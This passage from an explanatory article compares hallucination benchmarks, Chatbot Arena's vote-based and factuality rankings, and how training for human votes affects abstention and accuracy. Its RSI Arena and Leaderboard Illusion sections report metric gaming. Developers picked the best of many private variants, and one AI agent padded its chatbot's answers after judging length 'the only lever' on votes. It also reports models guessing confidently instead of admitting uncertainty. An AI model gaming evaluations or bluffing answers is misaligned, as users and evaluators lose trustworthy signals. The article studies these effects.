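| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 43 | Claude Fable 5, 65% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |

Claude 4.1 Opus was the first to lead, by guessing less. It got 36% of the questions right, slightly fewer than GPT-5, but only about 31% wrong, compared with 49% for GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead through higher accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it scored 13, and its accuracy was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, previously the most accurate model. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the top score to 33 by guessing less. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 40, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed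 mainly to higher accuracy.

A model can raise its net score by learning more facts or by making fewer bad guesses. These seem to depend on different things. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy was strongly related to size among models whose parameters are public, but that size predicted reliability less well. At the test's launch, Jackson and colleagues reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 because it guessed less often.

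General benchmark scores were also a poor guide to hallucination. Jackson and colleagues compared net scores with the firm's Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills. MiniMax-M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but had high hallucination rates, while Llama 3.1 405B did poorly on the index but had a low hallucination rate. Some of the models that guess least rank low on the index, but Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5.1 were among the leading models on net score and were also strong general models. This suggests that hallucinating less does not always lower other scores.

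Small differences between scores from different dates may not reflect real differences in performance. Claude Fable 5 scored 40 in June and 43 in August. In early August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade answers and reported slightly higher scores on the affected tests, which may explain the increase. GPT-6 Astra's one-point lead in September is therefore not meaningful.

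### Successive versions from the same developer

Comparing two versions of one company's model is fairer than comparing models from different companies, because the two versions probably have more in common. The figures below come from Jackson and colleagues' March 2026 results. "Neither" covers abstentions and partly correct answers.

| Earlier → later version | Earlier: correct / wrong / neither | Later: correct / wrong / neither | Hallucination rate |
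|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 55.9 / 40.1 / 4.0 | 55.3 / 22.3 / 22.4 | 91% → 50% |
| GLM-4.7 → GLM-5 | 29.3 / 63.9 / 6.9 | 26.9 / 24.9 / 48.3 | 90% → 34% |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 40.7 / 48.7 / 10.6 | 37.6 / 32.0 / 30.4 | 82% → 51% |
| GPT-4o, August → November 2024 | 23.7 / 45.4 / 30.9 | 19.7 / 30.4 / 49.9 | 59% → 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet → Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4 / 32.1 / 35.6 | 40.0 / 27.7 / 32.3 | 47% → 46% |
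| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3 Pro | 39.0 / 53.3 / 7.7 | 55.9 / 40.1 / 4.0 | 87% → 91% |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 37.6 / 32.0 / 30.4 | 43.8 / 44.8 / 11.4 | 51% → 80% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest evidence that a model can hallucinate less with almost no loss of accuracy. Its hallucination rate was 41 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, and its accuracy was less than one point lower. Wrong answers fell by almost 18 per 100 questions, and nearly all of these became abstentions or partly correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

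Gemini 3.1 Pro's combination of high accuracy and a low hallucination rate was rare at the time. Only 20 of the more than 200 models and settings in the March results had a lower hallucination rate. The most accurate of those 20, Sonnet 4.6, answered 40% of the questions correctly.

GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, lost slightly more accuracy. Per 100 questions, it got 2.4 fewer right and 39 fewer wrong than GLM-4.7. If the two models knew the same facts, only about 6% of the additional answers GLM-5 withheld would have been right. The same calculation gives about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16% for GPT-5.1 and 21% for the later GPT-4o. All four figures are well below the 50% threshold for net score, so withholding these answers raised the models' net scores.

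These percentages may understate how many correct answers a newer model loses by abstaining, because it may also know more than the old one, and the added knowledge can offset the loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro might have reached 58% or 60% if it had guessed as often as Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers could test this by asking it the same questions with an instruction to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did when they compared GPT-5-mini with o4-mini.

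xAI's Grok models may be a case where greater caution came with a larger loss of accuracy. Grok 4 got 41% right in March with a hallucination rate of 64%. Grok 4.20's hallucination rate was only 17% in April, but its net score wasn't among the top three, the lowest of which was 20. With that hallucination rate, any accuracy above about 32% would have put its net score above 20. Grok 4.20 was therefore at least nine points less accurate than Grok 4. It may also be a smaller model, in which case it would know less even if it guessed as often.

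Developers don't always reduce guessing from one release to the next. Gemini 3 Pro had a slightly higher hallucination rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it answered so many more questions correctly that it gave 13 fewer wrong answers per 100. GPT-5.2 gave more right and more wrong answers than GPT-5.1.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 followed a similar pattern in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Right and wrong answers each increased by about 1.8 per 100, so the net score stayed level. Fable 5.1 also gained four points on the Intelligence Index. Judged only by accuracy and the index, it is a clear improvement, but a user who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one would be slightly worse off on these questions.

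### The same model with more time to reason

Many models have a setting for how long they reason before answering. Adjusting it requires no new training, but it can change the hallucination rate as much as a new release does. The March results include the same models at several settings.

| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 29.1% | 64.0% | 90% |
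| GPT-5.1, high | 37.6% | 32.0% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 37.7% | 37.7% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 43.8% | 44.8% | 80% |

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 got more questions right and gave half as many wrong answers. GPT-5.2, by contrast, attempted many more questions at its highest reasoning setting and got about as many of the additional ones wrong as right. Longer reasoning can help a model detect when it lacks an answer, but it can also lead to a guess that seems good enough to give.

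This complicates comparing GPT-5.1, which ran at "high" effort, with GPT-5.2, which ran at "extra high". At medium effort, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 38% of questions and GPT-5 on 49%, with almost the same accuracy. OpenAI's models can therefore appear to have become either less cautious or more cautious, depending on which settings one compares.

### Why releases can't isolate RLHF

Gemini 3.1 Pro's nearly unchanged accuracy would make sense if Google had kept most of what the earlier model learned in pretraining and changed only the later stages. But the scores aren't enough to confirm this, and the later stages include much more than RLHF. Google could have gotten the same three scores by teaching the model to imitate abstentions, rewarding abstention in correctness-based RL, changing the instructions given to human raters, or adding a check on each answer.

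The other pairs have the same problem. A new release may have more parameters, newer data, longer reasoning and a different mixture of human and automatic rewards. The rise in Fable 5.1's hallucination rate and the fall in Gemini's are therefore not evidence of whether human raters prefer confident answers or reward honesty. To isolate the effect of RLHF, a developer would have to release two versions of a model that differ only in the human preference data, or at least publish scores from before and after RLHF.

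For Anthropic's recent models, the company's service sends some questions it flags as safety risks to a different Claude model. Artificial Analysis recorded this in about 8% of tasks when it tested Fable 5, mostly in scientific tests such as AA-Omniscience. The published score therefore describes the service customers use, including a few answers from an older model.

### Version 1.1 and the current leaders

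In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, the firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected questions with errors or ambiguities, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and the firm warns against comparing scores from the two versions.

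Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on accuracy, at 79%, and on net score, at 67. It therefore gets about 12% of questions wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Neither is among the top three for net score, where third place is 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would reach the top three with an accuracy above about 66%, so both must be at least 13 points less accurate than Fable 5.2 at the settings tested.

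Which model is better again depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a Gemini 4 model gets 50% of questions right. At a 4% hallucination rate, it would answer 2 of every 100 questions wrong and decline or only partly answer 48. If each wrong answer loses $L$ points, Fable 5.2 scores $79-12L$ and this Gemini model scores $50-2L$. Fable 5.2 is ahead until the penalty reaches about 2.9 points.

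The gap between the leaders doesn't show that caution lowered the Gemini models' accuracy, because those models come from a different company and may know fewer of these facts.

### Rankings that give credit for caution

AA-Omniscience also affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models. In the current Intelligence Index, accuracy on the test counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. This is a prominent exception to the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues found in most leading benchmarks in 2025.

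The index's weights may even reward too much caution. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 declined one that it now answers correctly. Its accuracy would fall from 79% to 78%, which would lower its index score by 0.10 points. But its hallucination rate would also fall, from about 57.1% to 54.5%, because the same 12 wrong answers would be a smaller share of the questions it didn't get right. That would raise its score by 0.13 points, for a net gain of about 0.03.

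A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points for its hallucination rate. A model that answered every question and got half right would also get 5 points, all for accuracy. They would also tie on net score, but withholding a correct answer would never raise a model's net score.

Google's factuality benchmark instead reports accuracy on all questions alongside accuracy on attempted ones. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and got 55.7% right overall, or 64.3% of those it attempted. It was therefore wrong on about 31% of all questions. Accuracy on attempted questions rewards caution, but a model could score 100% on it by answering one easy question and declining the rest. Readers therefore need both figures, or the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and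 declined.

### Everyday questions

In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested leading chatbots on everyday questions for its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Fact checkers and data scientists asked the chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and balance.

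On many questions the chatbots gave reliable answers, and none repeated the main false claims that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But some presented old information as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. They also credited sources inconsistently, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

Most of these faults would be hard to detect with AA-Omniscience, because each of its questions has a single short answer and supplies the necessary context. Someone who asks about a benefit or a voting rule may not know that the answer depends on where they live. A reply that gives the rule for each nation, or the date when the information was last correct, would be better than "I don't know". This kind of caution need not reduce a model's accuracy, since the reply still contains the answer.

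Full Fact asked only a few questions, all about life in Britain, so its results can't be used to rank developers or estimate a general hallucination rate. They do show that some of a model's errors can be easier to catch than others. If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, asking it twice may reveal the problem, and Kalai and colleagues' agreement check would make it abstain. The check would miss an outdated figure that the chatbot repeats every day, and fixing that error requires giving the model newer information rather than making it more cautious.

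## What wins votes on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask whatever they like and choose the reply they prefer, so it has no answer key like the one that lets AA-Omniscience deduct points for false answers. A model that gives a false answer loses votes only if visitors notice the error or dislike the reply for some other reason.

### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site works. A visitor types a question and sees answers from two models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes.

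A plain win percentage would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies the reward models in RLHF. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that A wins is

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

A model rated 1300 should beat a model rated 1200 in 64% of their decisive votes, and a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. The site's software fits the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If the first model won 75% of the votes between the two, their fitted ratings would be further apart.

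The ratings leave out information that matters for hallucination. Votes don't include the voter's reasons, and the usual calculation counts "both are bad" as a tie, with half a win for each model. Two models that give equally false answers to the same question therefore lose nothing relative to each other, even if the voter notices the errors.

### What style control can and can't correct

Voters tend to choose long and heavily formatted answers, so a developer could raise a model's rating by changing how its answers look. Style control tries to remove this advantage, and it has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. It adds a term to the prediction:

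$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\frac{\ln 10}{400}(R_A-R_B)+\sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big)$$

Here $z_f$ measures how much more of feature $f$ answer A has than answer B, in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is the strength of that feature's association with winning. The features are length, headers, list items and bold text. The software estimates the $\gamma_f$ and the ratings together from the votes. In 2024, Arena published a $\gamma_f$ of 0.249 for length. If two models have equal ratings and one gives an answer one standard deviation longer, the formula predicts that the longer answer will win 56% of the time. Style control attributes those extra wins to length, so they don't raise the model's rating.

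The adjusted rating estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. It can't show why long answers win, because votes don't record whether the extra length was padding or explained something the short answer left out. They also don't record whether headings helped or distracted the reader.

Controlling for style can change a ranking dramatically. In July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first on the live leaderboard of Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied Compar:IA and found no evidence that such adjustments make a ranking a better measure of ability, though the new order may look more plausible. When the researchers compared rankings from their own data with seven capability benchmarks, controlling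 for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, although none of the differences was statistically clear. To separate the effect of formatting on votes from that of content, someone would have to vary the formatting at random while keeping the content the same.

Style control also has no feature for truth or confidence. It treats a false answer and a carefully hedged one as identical in style if their length and formatting match, and Arena ranks factual accuracy separately. However, style control may reduce the penalty for a brief "I don't know", because it attributes part of the loss to the reply's length.

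### What predicts a vote

Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 137,000 decisive French votes on 116 models. They estimated how formatting, length, readability and vocabulary were each associated with winning, after accounting for which models had written the answers. When the analysis covered only formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning. Including length and language reduced the figure to 11%, which would raise an even chance of winning to 52.6%. More varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds, and greater length with 8% higher odds.

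These effects are modest and explain little about any single vote. The full analysis identified the winner 64.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for model identity and formatting alone. The association with bold text was 16% when people voted after a single message, but 3% when they had exchanged several messages with the models. People may rely less on appearance when they have more information, but those who continue a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

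When both answers were fairly short, an extra standard deviation of length raised an answer's odds of winning by 45%, compared with 6% among long answers. Incomplete replies and refusals would produce this pattern, because they are short and often unsatisfying. Zilinskas and colleagues did not measure refusals, hedges or factual errors separately, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

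In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for length. They had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model, then asked people at a conference and online to compare the results, with NVIDIA's own chatbot as a reference. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the answers were similar in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

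Some of this advantage came from bad short answers. The lowest-rated chatbot's median answer was only 473 characters long, and a fifth of its answers had fewer than 150. Huang and colleagues fitted length and formatting together and found larger coefficients for lists and bold text than for length, whose own effect could have been zero. So the 72% describes which answers people chose, but it doesn't measure how many more votes a model would win by padding its answers.

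The same study tested the chatbots on 600 questions from AA-Omniscience, and factual reliability didn't clearly predict votes. Across the ten trained chatbots, the rank correlation between net score and style-controlled rating, calculated from the published results, was 0.36 in the first round of training and voting and 0.04 in the second. With only ten chatbots, both are compatible with no relationship. NVIDIA's chatbot had the highest rating without style control in both rounds, and the lowest net score (−72.5). But voters asked for advice, analysis and explanations much more often than for obscure facts, so they had little chance to see the errors that AA-Omniscience detects.

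### How refusals and "I don't know" fare

Most direct evidence from Arena concerns refusals on ethical grounds. Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons, using a classifier to separate ethical refusals from those that cited a technical limitation. Kireyev (2026), summarising the result in *RAW*, reports that the win rate fell from 36% to 8% for ethical refusals. Technical refusals won significantly more often than ethical ones. They are closer to "I don't know", since both concern the model's ability rather than ethics.

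The rating formula gives a rough estimate of how much declining prompts lowers a model's rating. Suppose a model is level with its opponents and starts to decline an extra 5% of prompts, and its win rate on those prompts falls by 28 percentage points, as it does for ethical refusals. If the lost wins all become losses, its overall score falls from 50% to 48.6%, a drop of about 10 rating points. If it declined 30% of prompts, the share at which Xing expected users to abandon ChatGPT, it would lose about 59 points. Both figures probably overstate the effect of sensible abstention, because people seem to mind technical refusals less, and because a model that abstains only when unsure would have lost some of those votes anyway by answering wrongly.

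For hallucination, the most important comparison is between an abstention and a false answer to the same question, and an experiment outside Arena comes close to it. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) measured people's satisfaction with genuine answers, hallucinations and refusals. In every condition that included refusals, people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but average satisfaction remained slightly below that of a group that saw no refusals.

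This supports the idea that approval favours guessing, but the evidence comes from satisfaction ratings of separate replies, whereas Arena voters compare two. A voter who sees "I can't verify this" next to a confident answer may start to doubt the confident one, so the side-by-side layout could help a cautious model more than separate ratings do.

Kireyev studied whether people stop using a chatbot after it refuses a request. Because a model's output is partly random, it may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used logs from 15 models to compare what users did after each kind of response. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with precise results, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. These results give only limited support to Xing's prediction, because the study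 used prompts that a safety filter had scored as at least slightly risky, and a person who stops after one refusal may well return the next day.

### How reliable are the votes?

Chiang and colleagues found that Arena's votes agreed well with experts' judgments. Surge AI, however, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with free votes, and it gave few details of its method. The figure is also surprisingly high, since Surge should have disagreed with only about half the votes if every vote had named a winner chosen at random. Either its sample contained many ties or unusually poor votes, or the voters consistently favoured answers that Surge's reviewers disliked. Without more detail, the review is weak evidence about Arena as a whole, but it is a reason to check votes on factual questions against the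 facts.

Voters have also become harsher over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Changes in the prompts, the models and the website didn't explain the trend.

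Voters became stricter in 2024 but no better at choosing between answers. They rejected both answers more often, and when they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often as before. Since a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, stricter standards don't by themselves give a more truthful model a higher rating. The records contain no text, so it is unclear whether voters had become stricter about false claims, dull writing or something else.

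### When developers train for votes

Training can make models do more of whatever voters reward. The second round of *RSI Arena* shows this most directly. Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. The table shows how each agent used the votes and what changed. Ratings are style-controlled and relative to NVIDIA's chatbot, and length is the median answer in tokens.

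| Agent | Use of the votes | Relative rating | Answer length | Net score on AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Imitated preferred answers | −207 → −35 | 61 → 508 | −66.2 → −64.0 |
| Step 5 Preview | Imitated preferred answers | −160 → −62 | 326 → 322 | −66.5 → −65.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Imitated preferred answers | −156 → −96 | 269 → 375 | −60.5 → −61.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Imitated preferred answers | −70 → −61 | 523 → 414 | −53.5 → −63.3 |
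| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Preference pairs | −113 → −68 | 358 → 382 | −65.7 → −65.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | Preference pairs | −56 → −46 | 454 → 401 | −64.8 → −63.5 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Preference pairs | −69 → −83 | 335 → 322 | −65.0 → −67.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Preference pairs | −112 → −125 | 394 → 468 | −45.2 → −49.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rewrote its own answers | +1 → +7 | 519 → 305 | −63.7 → −62.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Did not train on them | −92 → −24 | 342 → 460 | −61.5 → −57.3 |

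Eight of the ten chatbots gained on NVIDIA's. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its chatbot to write more. But the chatbot trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers of the same length as before, and Astra's kept its place with much shorter ones.

Net scores rose for five chatbots and fell for five, and most changes were small enough to be due to chance on 600 questions. The three chatbots that gained most in rating all had slightly higher net scores. Training for votes therefore did not reliably make these models worse on obscure facts, nor did it make them much better. GLM-5.3's chatbot lost almost ten points. All the models started with very low scores, so they had little room to become less cautious.

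Training on preference pairs comes closest to RLHF. None of the four chatbots trained this way changed its net score by more than 4 points, but one abstained less often. The chatbot trained by MiMo-V2.6-Pro fell from 84.7 to 56.5 on BBQ, the social-bias test on which "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer, because it more often named a person without any basis. The other three scored about the same as before. MiMo-V2.6-Pro also trained its chatbot on other data, so the votes may not have caused the drop.

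Commercial developers can also use Arena to choose between versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they rejected. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Publishing only the best result inflates a rating even when all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got ratings of 1069 and 1052. Random variation in the votes easily explains this 17-point gap, which is larger than the drop from declining an extra 5% of prompts, roughly estimated. With that much variation, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The gain was larger in simulations where the versions really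 differed, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. In one place it reports about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20.

Developers can also optimise for votes by choosing among model versions that really differ. If people preferred the version that guessed more, a developer who chose by rating would release it, even without having trained any model to guess.

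In April 2025, Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, but the rating belonged to an experimental chat version that people couldn't download. LMArena said publicly that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version for human preference. The version Meta released ranked far lower when Arena added it. These rankings don't show whether more confident guessing contributed to the difference.

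Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer gains by training on Arena data. They trained a model on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from Arena. As that share rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited, which suggests that the model learned to handle the kind of prompts Arena users write rather than becoming more capable in general. The experiment used supervised training, not RLHF, and Arena-Hard doesn't measure hallucination directly.

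Arena replied that it had no secret policy and had always published results only for publicly available models. It also objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the 112% gain isn't evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues note that Arena-Hard scores have a 98.6% correlation with ratings on the site. But that correlation is for models in general and might not hold for one trained specifically on Arena's prompts. Arena is therefore right that the experiment doesn't establish a gain in votes. Its defence of the publication policy is less convincing, because publishing results only for released models lets a developer test many versions and show the public the best one.

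## Arena's factuality ranking

On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Arena reasoned that votes may not reflect whether an answer is true, because people find it slow and laborious to check claims by hand. The ranking covers Text Arena, the main chat leaderboard, and Search Arena, where models can look things up on the web. Visitors still see the vote-based rankings unless they switch factuality on.

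### From two answers to a combined rating

Arena first draws a random sample of battles, its name for comparisons between two anonymous answers. It extracts the individual claims from each answer and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. For example, it keeps claims about the US president's age or a default setting in a programming library, but drops opinions about the president's performance and details in a made-up story.

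AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels, so that about 80% of the claims rated 80% likely should turn out to be true. If $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ are the average probabilities for the claims in answers A and B, the factuality result for A is

$$f=\sigma\left(\frac{\bar p_A-\bar p_B}{\tau}\right)$$

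A result of 1 is a complete win, 0.5 a tie and 0 a complete loss. The number $\tau$ sets how much a given gap matters. Suppose A makes four claims rated 95% and one rated 20%, for an average of 80%, and B makes two claims rated 95%. With $\tau=0.1$, B would get 0.82 and A 0.18, even though A made twice as many claims that are probably true.

Arena chooses $\tau$ so that the factuality results vary as much as human votes do. Because most votes are complete wins or losses, many of the factuality results must also be close to 0 or 1. An answer with one false claim among five therefore probably loses heavily to an answer with none.

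Finally, Arena fits one rating per model by minimising

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}}+w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

plus a small penalty on extreme ratings. Each $L$ measures how badly the ratings predict one kind of result under the Bradley-Terry model, and $w$ is the factuality weight. The default is 25%, and visitors can't change it. In Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the company explains that this is enough to keep untruthful models from scoring high while respecting what people prefer.

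### How the ranking treats "I don't know"

An answer with no checkable claims has no average to compare, so Arena has separate rules for it.

| Checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| In both answers | Depends on the gap between the averages |
| In one answer, true on the whole | Tie |
| In one answer, false on the whole | Loss for the answer with the claims |
| In neither answer | None, so only the vote counts |

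Suppose one model answers "I don't know" to a question about a birthday, its opponent names a date, and the voter prefers the date. The abstaining model gets nothing from the vote. On the fact check, it gets half a win if the date is right and a full win if the date is wrong. With the fact check weighted at 25%, its combined score is 0.125 if the date is right and 0.25 if the date is wrong. If the voter recognised the wrong date and preferred "I don't know", the score would be 1.

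For questions like this, with a single short answer, the fact check reverses the incentive of accuracy scoring. Abstaining ties with a correct opponent and beats a wrong one, and a correct answer does roughly the same. A wrong answer loses to a correct opponent and roughly ties with a wrong one. Abstaining is therefore never much worse than answering. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, abstaining gains it an average of $\tfrac12(1-p)$ of a win over answering on the fact check.

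The votes could easily cancel this gain. If abstaining lowers the model's chance of winning the vote by $d$, it improves the combined result only when

$$0.25\times\tfrac12(1-p)\ >\ 0.75\,d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d\ <\ \frac{1-p}{6}$$

A model that is certain to be wrong gets a better rating by abstaining if that lowers its chance of winning the vote by less than about 17 percentage points. With a 25% chance of being right, the limit is 12.5 points. Ethical refusals on Arena lowered the win rate by 28 points. If voters disliked "I don't know" as much, guessing would still give a better rating at the default factuality weight. The weight would have to exceed about 36% for abstaining to be better, even for a model that is certain to be wrong. Voters probably dislike "I don't know" less than ethical refusals, so the default weight may be enough to favor abstaining in some cases. The calculation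 assumes that fact checks are decisive and that every battle includes both a vote and a fact check at the stated weights.

For long answers, however, declining to answer only ties with an opponent whose claims are mostly true, while a more accurate answer beats that opponent. A model that knows a lot about a subject can therefore do better on the fact check by answering carefully than by declining.

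### What two million claims show

Arena had labelled over 2 million claims by the time it launched the ranking.

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Battles checked | About 130,000 | About 40,000 |
| Claims labelled | Over 1.3 million | Over 700,000 |
| Battles with a checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | Nearly 10 |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

Claims were slightly more likely to be true in Search Arena than in Text Arena, but Search Arena answers contained about twice as many. The average Search Arena answer therefore had about one false claim, compared with about 0.65 in Text Arena. Arena automatically sends questions that need the web to Search Arena, and those may be harder, so this difference doesn't show that web search causes errors.

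The share of true claims varied slightly by field. It was highest in mathematics and lowest in legal and government tasks, where Full Fact also found errors.

Arena also rated models on fact checks alone, and these ratings had a weak positive correlation with the models' ratings from votes. If models could win votes only by being less factual, the correlation would be negative, so this result is evidence against a strict trade-off. But the correlation is too weak to treat votes as a measure of factuality. With a correlation of 0.2, for example, differences in votes would account for only 4% of the variation in factuality.

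A trade-off could still exist within a single model. A developer's newer models may be better liked and more truthful than its older ones because they are more capable in general, which would raise the correlation even if tuning any one of them for votes made it less truthful. *RSI Arena* came closest to testing this and found that training on votes had no consistent effect on factual reliability.

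### Why the most popular models fall

Most of the models with the highest vote-based ratings lose points as the factuality weight rises. The top models would probably lose points even if they were more truthful than average, so the drop doesn't show that voters reward falsehood.

Suppose the correlation is 0.2 and the most popular model is 2 standard deviations above the average on votes. Its expected factuality is then $0.2\times2=0.4$ standard deviations above the average. Treating the combined rating as a simple weighted average, a factuality weight of 25% gives

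$$0.75\times2+0.25\times0.4=1.6$$

The model drops from 2 to 1.6 even though it is more truthful than most. Mixing in something irrelevant, such as the number of letters in each model's name, would lower it to 1.5. For the same reason, the most truthful models would tend to fall if Arena started from fact checks and mixed in votes.

Differences between equally popular models are more informative. Arena found similar patterns by developer in both arenas.

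| Developer | As the factuality weight rises | Factuality over time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most GPT models gain or stay level | Steady improvement |
| xAI | Grok models gain or stay level | Good in Grok 4, much worse in Grok 4.1, better since |
| Anthropic | Claude models fall or stay level | Roughly level over the past year |
| Google | Gemini models fall or stay level | Highest in the Gemini 2.5 series, roughly level over the past year |
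| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 falls heavily | Large improvement from Muse Spark to version 1.1 |
| Baidu | Ernie 5.1 falls heavily | No trend reported |

Muse Spark 1.1 shows the most striking gap between popularity and factuality. The Aggregate Digest listed it sixth of 374 models on votes, but Arena found it less truthful than the top models from other developers. Grok 4.3 shows the opposite pattern. It is more truthful than its predecessors in the 4.1 series, but voters like it far less. Most open models also fall in the ranking as factuality is given more weight, though Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3 are among the exceptions.

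Nearly every developer's models became more popular over time, but only OpenAI's also became steadily more truthful. Popularity can evidently grow without much improvement in factuality. Google's and Anthropic's models became more popular over the past year without a clear decline in factuality.

Like other comparisons of released models, Arena's comparisons can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The results also depend on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro on AA-Omniscience, yet Arena found the 2.5 series to be Google's most truthful. AA-Omniscience gives models many chances to abstain on obscure questions, whereas Arena mostly measures the share of true claims in answers to ordinary requests.

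### What the fact checks miss

Averaging over claims, like factual precision, favours short, safe answers. Arena acknowledges this and calls its checking "very pedantic". It expects that only when the stakes are extremely high will people prefer a sparse but wholly true answer to a helpful one that is 90% true, so it still gives votes most of the weight.

The average can also reward padding, because every claim counts equally. An answer that gets the main point wrong but adds nine well-known facts would score nine out of ten, higher than the one out of two for an answer that gets the main point right and makes one minor mistake. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) instead scores answers from Search Arena by the important facts they contain, so a model can't improve its score by leaving those facts out.

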